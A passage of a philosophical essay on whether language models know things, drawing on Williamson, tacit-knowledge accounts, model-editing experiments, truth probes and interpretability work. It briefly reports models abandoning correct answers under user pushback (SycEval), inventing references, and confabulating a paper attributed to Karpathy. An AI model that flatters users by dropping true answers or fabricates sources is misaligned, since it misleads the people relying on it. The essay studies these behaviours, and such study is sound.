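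Magnus and Cohen's substitute also risks being empty. "The model kept its answer because it had a belief that would survive" hardly explains why the answer survived. They reply that whatever will make the belief last must already be present, and that a theory of how beliefs persist would describe it. But then those facts explain why the belief lasts, and for a language model they are mostly unknown. Saying that the model knows the answer doesn't supply them either. Magnus and Cohen seem right that we could do without the word "knows", but Williamson is right that we need more than true belief. His example suggests looking at how the model arrived at its answer.

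Logins also discusses the objection that a belief the burglar holds all night predicts the ransacking better than his knowledge when he arrived. It probably does, but Williamson asked what about the burglar at the start led him to stay. Similarly, a model's belief during the fifth challenge may explain its fifth reply, but not why it still had that belief.

### Does it matter whether the belief is true?

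In *Primeness, Internalism and Explanatory Generality* (2007), Bernard Molyneux argues that states which depend on things outside a person's head don't cause what the person does. According to Logins, one of Molyneux's cases is a burglar like Williamson's, except that someone removes the diamond just before he arrives. He still ransacks the house all night, but he can't know there is a diamond in it. In another case, a perfect physical duplicate takes the burglar's place and does the same. Molyneux concludes that we should explain all three burglars' behaviour by the internal state they share.

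This objection is especially strong for language models. Williamson himself describes a citizen who hasn't yet heard that Abraham Lincoln has been assassinated, and who no longer knows that Lincoln is President although nothing in him has changed. Likewise, if a head of state dies at noon, a model can't know at one o'clock that she is in office. But without a search tool, it will answer a question about her just as it would have at eleven, because its weights are the same. Knowledge can't explain its answer at one o'clock, and whatever does explain that answer would also explain the one at eleven.

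Logins replies that knowledge can explain some actions even if it doesn't explain every similar one, and that Molyneux needs to say what internal state is supposed to replace knowledge. The second point is weaker for a language model, because we at least know that the state must be in its weights and its input.

Another reply, in Williamson's *Where Did It Come From?* (2022), is that we usually want to explain behaviour described in terms of the outside world. We ask why Napoleon invaded Russia, not why his muscles moved in a certain way. Likewise, we can't explain why a model got the garden's location right without mentioning where the garden is. But an explanation that cited a true belief would also involve the garden's location.

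Knowledge explains more than true belief in the burglar's case because he keeps getting new evidence as he searches the house. A model without tools receives only what the user types, so the real location of Koraku-en has no further effect on it unless the user passes on information. A coding agent is more like the burglar. Suppose it correctly believes that a bug is in a certain file, but only because it thinks one function there divides by zero. When it runs the function and finds nothing wrong, it may move on to another file. If it knew the bug was in the first file because it had traced the error there, it would be more likely to keep looking. Attributing knowledge should therefore be more useful for explaining an afternoon's work by an agent than for explaining a single answer by a chatbot.

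People may also prefer to say "knows" because of habits they formed by dealing with other people. Nagel (2011), in *Knowledge as a mental state*, reports that psychologists routinely list knowledge among the mental states, and that attributing mere belief to others seems harder to learn than attributing knowledge. Logins describes an experiment in which people predicted what a woman called Laurie would say about whether Josh was in an apartment. Their predictions followed their judgements of what she knew more closely than their judgements of what she believed. These habits help to explain why it feels natural to say that a chatbot knows something, but they may mislead us about systems that work differently from people.

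### Five definitions and a survey

Williamson's argument doesn't depend on a definition of knowledge, and he thinks knowledge can't be defined in simpler terms. But researchers who test models for knowledge need some criterion. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five philosophical accounts of knowledge to language models. It also reports a survey in which 105 people rated statements of the five accounts from 1 to 5. The table counts 1 or 2 as disagreement and 4 or 5 as agreement.

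| Account | What it takes for a model to know something | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief (Crispin Sartwell) | It is true, and the model believes it, believes everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief (Robert Nozick) | It is true, the model believes it, and there is a justification, such as a sound chain of reasoning | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
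| Knowledge as basic (Williamson) | It is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue (Linda Zagzebski) | It is true, and the model believes it only because of an aim at truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Correct predictions (J.L. Austin) | The model probably has a coherent true belief in it and in the relevant things that follow from it | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

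Only about 53 respondents were philosophers (about half) and about 38 were computer scientists (36%). The wording may also have affected the results. The survey didn't mention that the first account requires a model to believe everything that follows, and the researchers suspect that the word "useful" put some people off the last one.

Asked whether language models know things now, 54% of the philosophers in the survey said no and 11% said yes. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. More people in both groups, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists, thought that models could know things in theory.

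We can learn little about Williamson's argument from the heavy vote against his account, because the version for language models doesn't require what is in the knowledge bank to be true, whereas Williamson holds that nobody can know something false. That version also leaves out what made the burglar's knowledge explanatory, namely that he would probably keep his belief while he searched. The two most popular accounts are closer to the burglar example, because both add a condition about what supports or produces the belief, and the burglar who gives up early is the one with a bad reason for his belief.

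Whether a model knows a particular fact can depend on the definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, whether platypuses are mammals. It answered that they are, and that they have fur. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. So it doesn't know that they are mammals by the strict true-belief account. But when the researchers asked for a step-by-step explanation, it listed the features platypuses share with other mammals and answered that they are mammals despite the exceptions. The researchers concluded that it has justified true belief. It also passes Austin's test, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is true of most mammals and so usually leads to correct predictions.

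This tests coherence at one moment, so it doesn't show whether the model would keep its answer if someone disputed it. The contradiction is also doubtful. A person who says that mammals don't lay eggs may mean only that they generally don't, and we wouldn't conclude that she doesn't know what a platypus is. In any case, nobody believes everything that follows from her beliefs, so the strict account would rule out most human knowledge too.

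### Do correct answers survive?

If models know the answers they get right, we would expect most of those answers to stay correct when the questions are reworded. Lunardi and colleagues tested this in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) by rewording all the questions in six benchmarks and testing 34 models on the new versions. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same, but their scores fell significantly, so some of their correct answers had depended on the original wording.

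In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro would change their answers to mathematics and medical questions when a user objected. The researchers argued for a wrong answer if the model had been right and for the right answer if it had been wrong. Some objections were bare assertions and others cited supposed sources. The models changed their answers in 58% of all cases, going from wrong to right in 43.5% of all cases and from right to wrong in 14.7%.

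The second figure, 14.7%, understates how easily the models gave up correct answers, because it is a share of all cases, including those where the first answer was wrong. At least 43.5% of cases began with a wrong answer, so at most 56.5% began with a right one. The models therefore abandoned at least 14.7/56.5, or about 26%, of their correct first answers. Objections with citations led them to do so most often. But an apparent source is some evidence, even if misleading, and a person who knows something might also waver if shown one.

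These results don't directly test Williamson's prediction, because the researchers sorted the answers by whether they were correct, not by whether the model knew them. The correct answers that the models gave up may have been the ones they had reached by luck or by a bad rule. The models are also old, so the percentages may not hold for models of late 2026.

A model may also keep an answer for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. Kumaran and colleagues (2025) gave models advice about a question they had already answered, and either showed them their first answer or hid it. The models were less likely to change their answer when it was shown. Their weights were the same in both conditions, so showing the first answer caused some of the persistence.

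Giving in also doesn't show that a model has lost what it knew. If a user insists that Koraku-en is in Kyoto and the model agrees, it may just be going along with the user. Its weights still contain whatever produced "Okayama", and it will probably say "Okayama" again in a new conversation. We could check by asking, later in the same conversation, which railway station is closest to the garden. If the model names one in Okayama, the information is still guiding some of its answers. If it names one in Kyoto, the user's claim has affected more than one reply.

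### Stating a rule and breaking it

The burglar's knowledge explains what he does as well as what he would say about diamonds. In *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots* (2025), Jan Broersen argues that a chatbot's knowledge never explains its behaviour in this way. He accepts that chatbots know things in the sense in which a book contains knowledge, but he thinks they never act on the basis of what they can tell us about a subject.

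Broersen's main example is chess. A chatbot can recite the rules perfectly, including obscure ones that many amateurs don't know, and then make an illegal move in the middle of a game. According to Broersen, this is because it learned to state the rules from texts that state them, but learned to play from records of games. He also got a chatbot to agree that it should comply with users' special requests and then asked it to stop responding, which it couldn't do. This example is weaker, because the software makes a chatbot reply to every message. Broersen anticipates this objection and replies that a chatbot that can't stay silent should be able to tell us so.

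Broersen supports his claim with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on chess books that all describe the rules wrongly but contain only games played by the correct rules. The model would learn to state the wrong rules and play by the right ones, and nothing in its training would reveal the conflict. He concludes that even in ordinary models, stated knowledge and behaviour agree only because both come from human authors whose words and actions mostly agree. More training would make them agree more closely, but it would not make one cause the other.

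The thought experiment shows that training on next-token prediction doesn't guarantee a connection, but ordinary training may still produce one. When the texts agree, a network might save space by using the same internal structure both to state a rule and to follow it. The illegal moves don't rule this out, since someone playing chess blindfold may know the rules perfectly and still make an illegal move because she has forgotten where a bishop is. We could test whether a model uses the rules it states by editing whatever leads it to say that knights move in an L-shape and checking whether it starts to move its knights differently.

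Broersen also concedes that when developers put instructions in a hidden prompt, the chatbot's behaviour does depend on the knowledge stated there. He thinks this creates new disconnects, because the instructions may conflict with what the model learned in training. Still, this exception shows that a statement can guide what a chatbot does. It remains open whether statements the chatbot could make from its weights ever do the same.

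People don't always do what they know they should, either. Broersen replies that when we point out such a conflict to someone, she gives reasons or excuses and then changes either her behaviour or her view. A chatbot apologises because it was trained to, and may then repeat the mistake. Broersen's description fits people at their best, since many also apologise and carry on. But a smoker who knows that smoking is dangerous usually shows it somehow, perhaps by trying to quit or telling his children not to start. His knowledge explains these actions even though it doesn't stop him from smoking.

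We can look for similar signs in a model. Suppose a model says that one should never invent a reference, and then invents one. Its knowledge of the norm would explain why it gives the same advice in different words, but we would be wrong to infer from this that it will follow the advice. We could ask it to check someone else's list of references, or remind it of the norm before it writes its own. If it spots the invented references, or invents fewer after the reminder, then the norm affects more than what it says about norms. We could also compare

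P(follows the norm | states it) and P(follows the norm | doesn't state it)

across many models and norms. If the two were equal, hearing a model state a norm would tell us nothing about whether it will follow it. If the first were higher, this might still be because both come from the same training texts, as Broersen thinks. To rule that out, we would have to change what a model says about a norm and see whether its conduct changes too.

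## Tacit knowledge as a claim about unseen structure

A chatbot that can both state how knights move and move them correctly may use one structure in its weights for both tasks or a separate one for each. If someone says the chatbot knows how knights move, and means that a single structure underlies everything it does with knights, they are making a claim about the model's internals. They can make that claim without examining those internals, but it could be false.

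The philosopher Martin Davies developed an account of knowledge along these lines around 1990, when philosophers were debating whether neural networks could follow rules. He called it tacit knowledge.

### Between conforming to a rule and having it written down

Budding, who applies Davies's account to language models, places tacit knowledge between two other ways of having a rule. At one extreme, the rule is written down in the system. Cyc, a 1980s expert system, has a database of statements. If a user asks such a system for the capital of France, it finds the statement that names Paris and returns "Paris". We can explain the answer by pointing to the statement, because the program had to retrieve it. At the other extreme, a system merely conforms to a rule if its outputs match what the rule would give. This condition is easy to meet, which is why the rules about ears and pupils fit the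 same network for telling cats from dogs.

A system that knows a rule tacitly must have an internal structure that corresponds to the rule and guides its behaviour, even though the rule isn't written out anywhere. Most English speakers have never heard of the rule that size comes before colour, but they say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball". If they know this rule tacitly, something in them produces the same order for balls, houses and buses, though a linguist would need a lot of interpretation to find it.

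Some philosophers doubt that tacit knowledge is really knowledge. Budding mentions that a speaker may lack the concepts to state such a rule, and that she uses it only for a narrow purpose such as forming sentences, whereas she can use a belief for almost anything. For example, believing that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris can help her book a flight or win a quiz. Budding sets the dispute aside and asks only what tacit knowledge would explain. Tacit knowledge is also closer to belief than to knowledge in one respect, because Davies's conditions don't require the rule guiding a system to be true.

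### A toy network and its three constraints

Budding explains Davies's conditions with an imaginary network that has only two outputs, "Paris" and "Berlin". It receives prompts about tourist attractions, such as "The Brandenburg Gate is located in" or "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to", and always completes them correctly. Three constraints determine whether it has tacit knowledge of where the attractions are.

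*Semantic description* requires that the inputs and outputs represent something. A language model meets this constraint easily, because its inputs and outputs are words.

*Causal systematicity* requires that the processing inside the network follow the pattern of meaning in those inputs and outputs. All the prompts about the Eiffel Tower concern the same fact, so one component or process, the causal common factor, should help produce "Paris" in response to each of them. Another should help produce "Berlin" in response to prompts about the Brandenburg Gate.

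*Syntactic structure* requires that all the prompts about the tower share some property inside the network that sends them to the same common factor. Davies uses "syntax" to mean the physical property of an input that determines what the network does with it, as a coin's shape determines which slot it falls into in a sorting machine. The term does not refer to grammar here.

A second network might give the same answers by memorising each prompt with its answer. A separate process would lead from each prompt to "Paris", so the network would have no common factor. Block's lookup table for conversations is the extreme case of such a system.

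An intervention can distinguish the two networks. Suppose there are five prompts about the tower and five about the gate. In the systematic network, changing the common factor for the tower should change all five answers about the tower and none about the gate. In the memorising network, changing one of the stored pairs should change only one of the ten answers.

The result may also show that the network is systematic in an unexpected way. If changing one component also spoiled the answers about the Louvre and Notre-Dame, that component would be a common factor for sights in Paris. We would then have been wrong to say that the network has a separate piece of knowledge about the tower, but right to say that it hasn't memorised each prompt.

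### Quine's challenge

In 1970 the philosopher W.V. Quine raised a difficulty for Noam Chomsky's suggestion that speakers have tacit knowledge of grammar. Many different sets of rules can describe the same speech equally well. If the speaker can't state any of them, what could make it true that one set guides her and the others merely fit her speech?

Gareth Evans answered with a tiny language that has ten names and ten predicates, and so 100 sentences of the form "Anna is tall". One theory of what a speaker knows has 100 entries, one for the meaning of each sentence. Another has 21, one for the meaning of each word and a rule for combining them. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning, so nothing the speaker says while she is healthy and fluent will decide between them. But if an injury makes her forget what "Anna" means, she should lose all ten sentences about Anna if she has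 20 words and a rule, whereas she might lose only one if she has 100 separate entries. The theories also differ on what happens when she learns a new name, because only the combining rule would let her understand ten new sentences at once.

Budding gives the same kind of answer for networks. Two systems may ordinarily behave the same way, but an experimenter can intervene on them to find out which causal structure each one has. Quine's challenge is therefore much weaker when someone can carry out the intervention. It would still apply to two sets of rules that implied the same structure and the same effects of every intervention, but then it is hard to see what a dispute over which set is correct would be about.

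*Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) discusses another possibility, which it calls the "Newtonian" account. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had suggested that a classical theory with rules describes an idealised part of what a network does, much as Newton's laws describe the motion of large objects without describing the underlying physics. On this account the rules are useful for predicting the network's behaviour, but that behaviour doesn't result from the network embodying them, even tacitly. The article contrasts this with a "rogue" account, on which a system has two parts or aspects, one of which does embody the rules.

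Someone who accepts the Newtonian account could still say that a model knows where the Eiffel Tower is, and could use that statement to predict most of the model's answers, but would not expect to find a common factor behind them. On that account, an intervention might change "Paris" on three of the five prompts and also change an answer about something unrelated.

### Does "coffee" look the same every time?

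Davies himself thought that typical neural networks fail the constraint of syntactic structure. A classical program uses the same symbol for coffee wherever it occurs. In a network that represents things by patterns spread over many units, the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may differ from the one in "a cup of coffee". If the inputs about coffee share no property, nothing guarantees that they will engage the same process, and without that guarantee Davies saw no causal systematicity.

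Budding replies that the constraint is too strict. Language models turn words into vectors (lists of numbers) called embeddings, and words with similar meanings get similar embeddings. She proposes that it is enough for inputs with similar meanings to have embeddings that are close together, because this closeness can lead the model to process them in the same way.

In one way the strict constraint is easier to meet than this exchange suggests. In a typical language model, the token for "coffee" starts out as the same vector in every sentence, apart from information about its position, and only later layers mix in the context. So two prompts that contain the words "Eiffel Tower" share an identical property at the start. But "Gustave Eiffel's most famous work" shares little of it, so that case depends on Budding's weaker constraint. Closeness alone doesn't ensure a common process, since a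 network could process two neighbouring vectors differently. Budding acknowledges that it is hard to confirm that the process is the same, and relies on experiments in which researchers changed a fact in a model and the change carried over to rewordings.

### Finding a fact and rewriting it

The main experiment is from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They first looked for the place where a model stores a fact, using a method called causal tracing. It compares three runs of the same network:

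1. In the clean run, the network reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and predicts "Paris".
2. In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "The Eiffel Tower", and the network no longer predicts "Paris".
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but return one activation, at one layer and one word, to its value in the clean run.

The importance of an activation is the amount of the answer that it brings back:

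effect = P(Paris | noise, one activation restored) − P(Paris | noise).

In a hypothetical example, noise reduces the probability of "Paris" from 90% to 5%, and restoring one activation raises it to 45%. That activation therefore has an effect of 40 percentage points.

Restoring the last word's activation in the final layer predictably brings the answer back, because the network computes its prediction from that activation. The more interesting site was in the middle layers, at "Tower", the last word of the subject. The important components there were the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the vector at each position separately.

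Meng and colleagues suggested that one of these MLPs works like a set of pairs of keys and values. The vector that reaches its last matrix W is a key k, which stands for the subject. Multiplying the two gives a value v = Wk, which carries properties of the subject, such as its location. To move the tower to Rome, they needed a new matrix Ŵ that turns the tower's key k\* into a value v\* that makes the model predict "Rome", while disturbing the values for other keys as little as possible. This is a least-squares problem with one constraint, and its solution is

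Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

Here C is a matrix that summarises which keys occur in a large sample of text. The added part is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name, rank-one model editing (ROME).

We can check the formula by applying Ŵ to a key. For the tower's own key, the fraction cancels and leaves Ŵk\* = v\*, as required. For any other key k, the value changes by (v\* − Wk\*) multiplied by

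r = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

If a reworded question produces nearly the same key as the original, r is close to 1 and the answer should change too. A question about the Colosseum should keep its answer if its key is very different, since r should then be close to 0. The edit can therefore change the answers to many prompts, but only if they already produce similar keys at this matrix.

Meng and colleagues inserted thousands of false facts, one at a time, into GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. After an edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 96.4% of reworded prompts, compared with 24.7% before. They also tested prompts about related subjects whose answers should not have changed, such as other things in Paris. The correct answer had the higher probability on 75.4% of these prompts, compared with 78.1% before. They got similar results with a larger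 model called GPT-J. Budding takes results of this kind as "preliminary evidence" that the MLP is a causal common factor.

We would expect these scores from her systematic toy network, but not from a network that had memorised each wording separately. But the scores compare only two answers. The new answer can be more likely than the old one and still less likely than some third answer, in which case the model wouldn't print it.

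### Where a fact is and where an edit works

If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best at that place. Peter Hase and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) by making the edits at layers that tracing had not picked out. They found that the edits worked about as well there, and that tracing results were of almost no help in choosing which layer to edit.

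A successful edit shows that a place in the model can control the answers, but not that it produced them before the edit. If everything the model computes about the tower passes through several layers, an edit at any of them may change the final answer. Similarly, somebody can redirect a parcel by changing its label at any depot along its route, but this doesn't show that the sender wrote the address at that depot.

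This also affects the test meant to separate the two toy networks. Suppose a network had memorised its five prompts about the tower but sent all five results through one channel on the way to the output. An experimenter who wrote "Rome" into that channel would change all five answers and might wrongly conclude that one stored fact had produced them. A better experiment would also remove what is at the chosen place and check that all the answers about the tower fail together while other answers remain correct. This experiment could still mislead if the network has a backup for what was removed.

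Budding concludes more cautiously from Hase and colleagues that tracing might not reliably find the common factors. A fact may be spread over several layers, some of which duplicate the work of others. The same units may also take part in many unrelated processes, so changing them could have side effects. The model could still have a common factor for the tower's location, but these possibilities make that claim harder to test than the toy network suggests.

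### What should change along with the fact

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, reports that editing a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome often works in only one direction. The edited model advises someone who wants to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome, but doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "The Eiffel Tower". A person who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would mention it if asked for a famous tower there. The edits also depend on particular words, so "cheese" and "fromage" have to be edited separately.

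The formula makes the one-way result unsurprising. The edit attaches a new value to the key for the tower. A prompt about Rome produces a key for Rome, so r is near 0 and the matrix returns what it returned before the edit. The model may have stored the original fact in the same one-sided way, with one structure for questions that begin with the tower and another for questions that begin with Paris. In that case there would be two common factors where we assumed one, and "it knows that the tower is in Paris" would wrongly suggest that a single structure underlies both kinds of answer.

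In 2023 two other groups, one led by Roi Cohen and the other by Zexuan Zhong, built sets of questions about facts that follow from an edit in one or more further steps. After changing who holds an office, for instance, they asked about the new office-holder's spouse. Models edited with the methods of the time usually answered correctly about the changed fact but often failed on its consequences.

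These failures may occur because the edit reached only some of the places where the model uses the fact, or because the model rarely combined such facts in the first place. We can separate the two explanations by asking the unedited model questions of the same form. If the model can name the tower's country before the edit but not after, the edit missed something the model normally uses. If it couldn't before the edit either, we learn about the limits of its reasoning but little about how it stored the fact.

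By 2025 the direct results also looked weaker. Wanli Yang and colleagues found in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that editing methods succeeded on only 38.5% of questions when the model had to write its own answers, although earlier evaluations had reported more than 95%. Much of the difference came from a practice called teacher forcing, in which earlier evaluators scored a long answer by giving the model the correct words so far and asking only for the next one, so a wrong word did not affect the rest of the answer. Yang and colleagues also made edits one after another in the same model, and performance had collapsed by 1,000 edits.

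Poor editing results don't show that models lack common factors, since a crude edit can fail even on a model that has them. But Budding used the success of editing as evidence that the factors exist, and that evidence gets weaker as edits succeed less often and as less follows from the ones that succeed.

### Looking for a mark of truth

Researchers used the editing experiments to look for individual facts. Others have looked for something more general, an internal mark by which a model distinguishes true statements from false ones. A model might have tacit knowledge of many facts and still lack such a mark, just as an atlas contains thousands of facts without one.

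Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that we should look for this mark because the usual ways of measuring a person's beliefs don't work on models. We can ask a person to choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if a coin lands heads, to see which she thinks is more likely. A language model can't receive the dollar and may not care about it. But researchers can read and change everything inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for an internal representation to count as belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

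- *Accuracy*: the representation should mostly mark true statements as true, at least on topics where we expect the model to be right. Otherwise it couldn't help explain why the model succeeds.
- *Coherence*: it should mark "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" in opposite ways, treat rewordings alike, and extend to combinations of sentences.
- *Uniformity*: it should work in the same way for cities, numbers and plants.
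- *Use*: the model should rely on it in working out what to write.

The case for requiring several standards rests on probes that met one and still failed. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes to read from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and got high accuracy. But their statements were all positive, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements, such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had found something that correlated with truth in the original statements, not truth itself.

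Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) trained a probe without telling it which statements were true. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. If the probe gives a statement the probability p and its negation the probability q, training reduces

(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from giving both of them 50%. A probe gets a perfect score if it gives every true statement 1 and every false one 0, but also if it gives 1 to whatever most people in the West believe and 0 to its negation, provided that they have an opinion about everything. We can't tell these probes apart by coherence alone. Levinstein and Herrmann found that a probe trained this way was also unreliable when sentences contained negations.

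A representation of truth that works uniformly for statements about cities, numbers and plants is less likely to be an accident of one set of sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence against such uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction in a model's activations that separates true from false can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. The model might track truth separately for different kinds of statements, or better methods might find a single representation that current probes miss.

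The standard requires that a model use the information because probes can also find information it doesn't use. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, includes the same requirement in a general account of when a state inside a system represents something. The state must carry information about the thing, the system must be able to exploit that information, doing so must enable robust behaviour towards the thing, and the state must play a causal role in that behaviour. A street map of Toronto carries information about the ink its printer had in stock, but someone finding her way with the map doesn't use that information, so the map doesn't represent the ink to her.

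Information in this sense is a quantity. If X is whether a statement is true and R is the state of the model, then

I(X, R) = H(X) − H(X | R),

where H measures uncertainty in bits. If half the statements are true, H(X) is 1 bit. A reading that is right 80% of the time, equally for true and false statements, leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so it carries about 0.28 bits. One that is right half the time carries none. But a reading that was always wrong would carry a full bit, because we could simply reverse it. The amount of information therefore doesn't settle whether the model has a true belief, a false one, or no use for the information at all.

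Testing for use again requires an intervention. Marks and Tegmark asked models whether statements were true, then changed the activations that seemed to encode truth and checked whether the models' answers changed. Herrmann and Levinstein also want to see effects beyond these answers. Suppose a model advises a user to take an umbrella in the rain. If researchers change its activations to mark "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it should recommend something else, such as a newspaper. This is harder to test than the use of a grammatical feature. We know which verb form should follow if "people" is marked as singular, but what a model should do with a false belief depends on its other beliefs and its goals.

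Herrmann and Levinstein think that if no representation meets the standards, it would be much less helpful to describe models as having beliefs. Interpretationists needn't agree, since they can attribute beliefs that predict behaviour well, whatever is inside the model. The failed probes count against the explanation that a model gives true answers because it marks some statements as true and uses those marks when answering. The model could still give true answers in some other way, such as through separate structures for separate facts.

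### A log of everything a system thinks

Chalmers proposes a more ambitious goal, which he calls thought logging. Researchers would build a second system that takes the full details of an AI system's workings as input and produces a running list of what the first system believes, wants and intends. In his chess example, the log lists, in order, the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself.

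He thinks a list of active concepts would not be enough. If the concepts of killing and of humans are active in a system, it may be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". And even if we know a system represents a war, we need to know whether it believes the war has happened or wants it to happen. Current methods can't fully show this. Causal tracing deals with one fact at a time, which researchers must choose in advance. Ordinary probes have the same limit and work only for something like belief, not for goals. A model's written reasoning comes in whole sentences, but it is often an inaccurate record of how the model reached its answer.

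In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues came closest to producing an entry in the log that Chalmers describes. They trained one probe to identify names in a text, another to identify countries, and a third to detect which name the model had tied to which country. Together, the probes let them read from the model's activations, for example, that Greg lives in Italy. This method recovers whole propositions from their parts, but only the kinds of proposition that the researchers had trained probes for.

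Even with better methods, if Dennett is right that rival descriptions can fit the same behaviour equally well, what goes in the log will depend partly on who designs it. Chalmers thinks facts about the system's internal states and environment will help determine what it believes, and he allows that we may have to replace "belief" and "desire" with more precise categories.

Suppose the log recorded that a model believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and we also had a complete account of the model's algorithm. Chalmers accepts that the account of the algorithm might predict the model's behaviour better. He would still want the log, partly because the algorithm would not give the model's reasons, and partly because a complete causal account can miss a generalisation, as with Dennett's two black boxes. But the same entry could appear for a model that uses one structure for all its answers about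 the tower and for a model that uses hundreds of separate ones, and the two models would react differently to an edit or to damage. Chalmers suggests that an ideal log would also list the mechanism responsible for each attitude. That log would include what Davies's account requires, and its entries would no longer be claims about unseen structure.

### A known name and an unknown one

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025 by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, identifies part of such a mechanism. It traces what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a person. The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but replied that it couldn't say when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name.

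The researchers analysed the model through a substitute network that imitates it using more readable parts, called features. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers label by what activates it and what it makes the model do. They found a group of features that lead the model to decline, which are active by default when a user asks a question. Other features become active when a name familiar from the model's training appears, and they suppress the first group. The model declines to answer about Batkin because that name, unlike Jordan's, doesn't switch the refusal off.

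They checked this by switching on the features for familiar names while the model was answering the question about Batkin. It then answered that he plays chess. The same mechanism seems to cause a mistake that the model makes without intervention. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. The researchers suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model could not retrieve the title of one of his papers.

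The statement that Claude answered because it knows which sport Jordan plays needs correcting if it is meant to explain why Claude answered instead of declining. Familiarity with a name lets the answer through, whether or not the model has the right answer. We couldn't have learned this from Jordan alone, because the model has the right answer as well as a familiar name, whereas with Karpathy it has only the familiar name. The mechanism also leads us to expect that invented answers will be most common for people whose names are familiar but about whom the model has learned little. We couldn't have predicted this from "it knows" or "it doesn't know".

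The refusal about Batkin is a case of replacement. Claude declines by default, and nothing about the name stopped it from declining. This mechanism doesn't require Claude to have searched its memory, found nothing and realised that it didn't know.

The mechanism for familiar names doesn't explain why the answer was "basketball", because the same features produced "chess" when the researchers switched them on for Batkin. Something else must link Jordan to basketball. Saying that Claude knows Jordan's sport is still a claim about that link. We could test it as Budding suggests, by checking whether one structure underlies the answers to "Which sport does Jordan play?", "What game made him famous?" and the same questions in French.

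The evidence comes from one model released in 2024, studied through a substitute that imitates it imperfectly. The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even so, this partial account of the mechanism showed that "it knows" had combined two abilities, recognising a name and having the right answer about the person, which can fail separately.

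## Explaining by the concepts a model has

Saying that Claude has the concept of basketball credits it with something more general than knowing a single fact, such as which sport Michael Jordan plays. The concept should also help it with players and games that its training text never mentioned. Similarly, someone who has the concept of a sonnet can pick out the sonnets in a book she hasn't read before. If a friend says he has written one, she can infer that it has fourteen lines, and she can understand "a sonnet about a dishwasher" the first time she hears the phrase. People attribute concepts mainly to explain abilities such as sorting new cases, drawing inferences and recombining ideas.

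### The concept of a haiku

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes a concept as a set of rules for classifying things. The concept of a haiku, for example, lets someone sort haikus from other poems. "Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809" is a fact rather than a concept because it gives no such rules.

Suppose a model gives the usual rule for a haiku in English, which is three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. We could explain its answer by saying that it knows the rule, or that it has the concept of a haiku.

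| What we observe | "It knows that a haiku has 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | "It has the concept of a haiku" |
|---|---|---|
| It states the rule, however we ask | Accounts for this | Makes this likely, though a poet who writes by ear might never have counted |
| It says that a haiku has 17 syllables in all | Accounts for this if the model can add | Accounts for this if the model can count and add |
| It picks out the haikus among unfamiliar poems | Accounts for this only if the model also counts syllables and uses the rule when sorting | Accounts for this |
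| It writes a haiku about a tax return, or supplies a missing second line | Accounts for this only if the model also uses the rule when writing | Accounts for this |

Applying the rule whenever it is relevant is a large part of what we mean by having the concept. This answers the objection that the concept adds nothing because a model that knows the rule, can count syllables and applies the rule whenever it is relevant will do all of these things anyway.

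A concept can also explain mistakes. Someone who thinks haikus have 5, 8 and 5 syllables doesn't know the rule, because nobody can know something false. But we can still explain her poems with her slightly wrong concept of a haiku, and predict that they will all be wrong in the same way.

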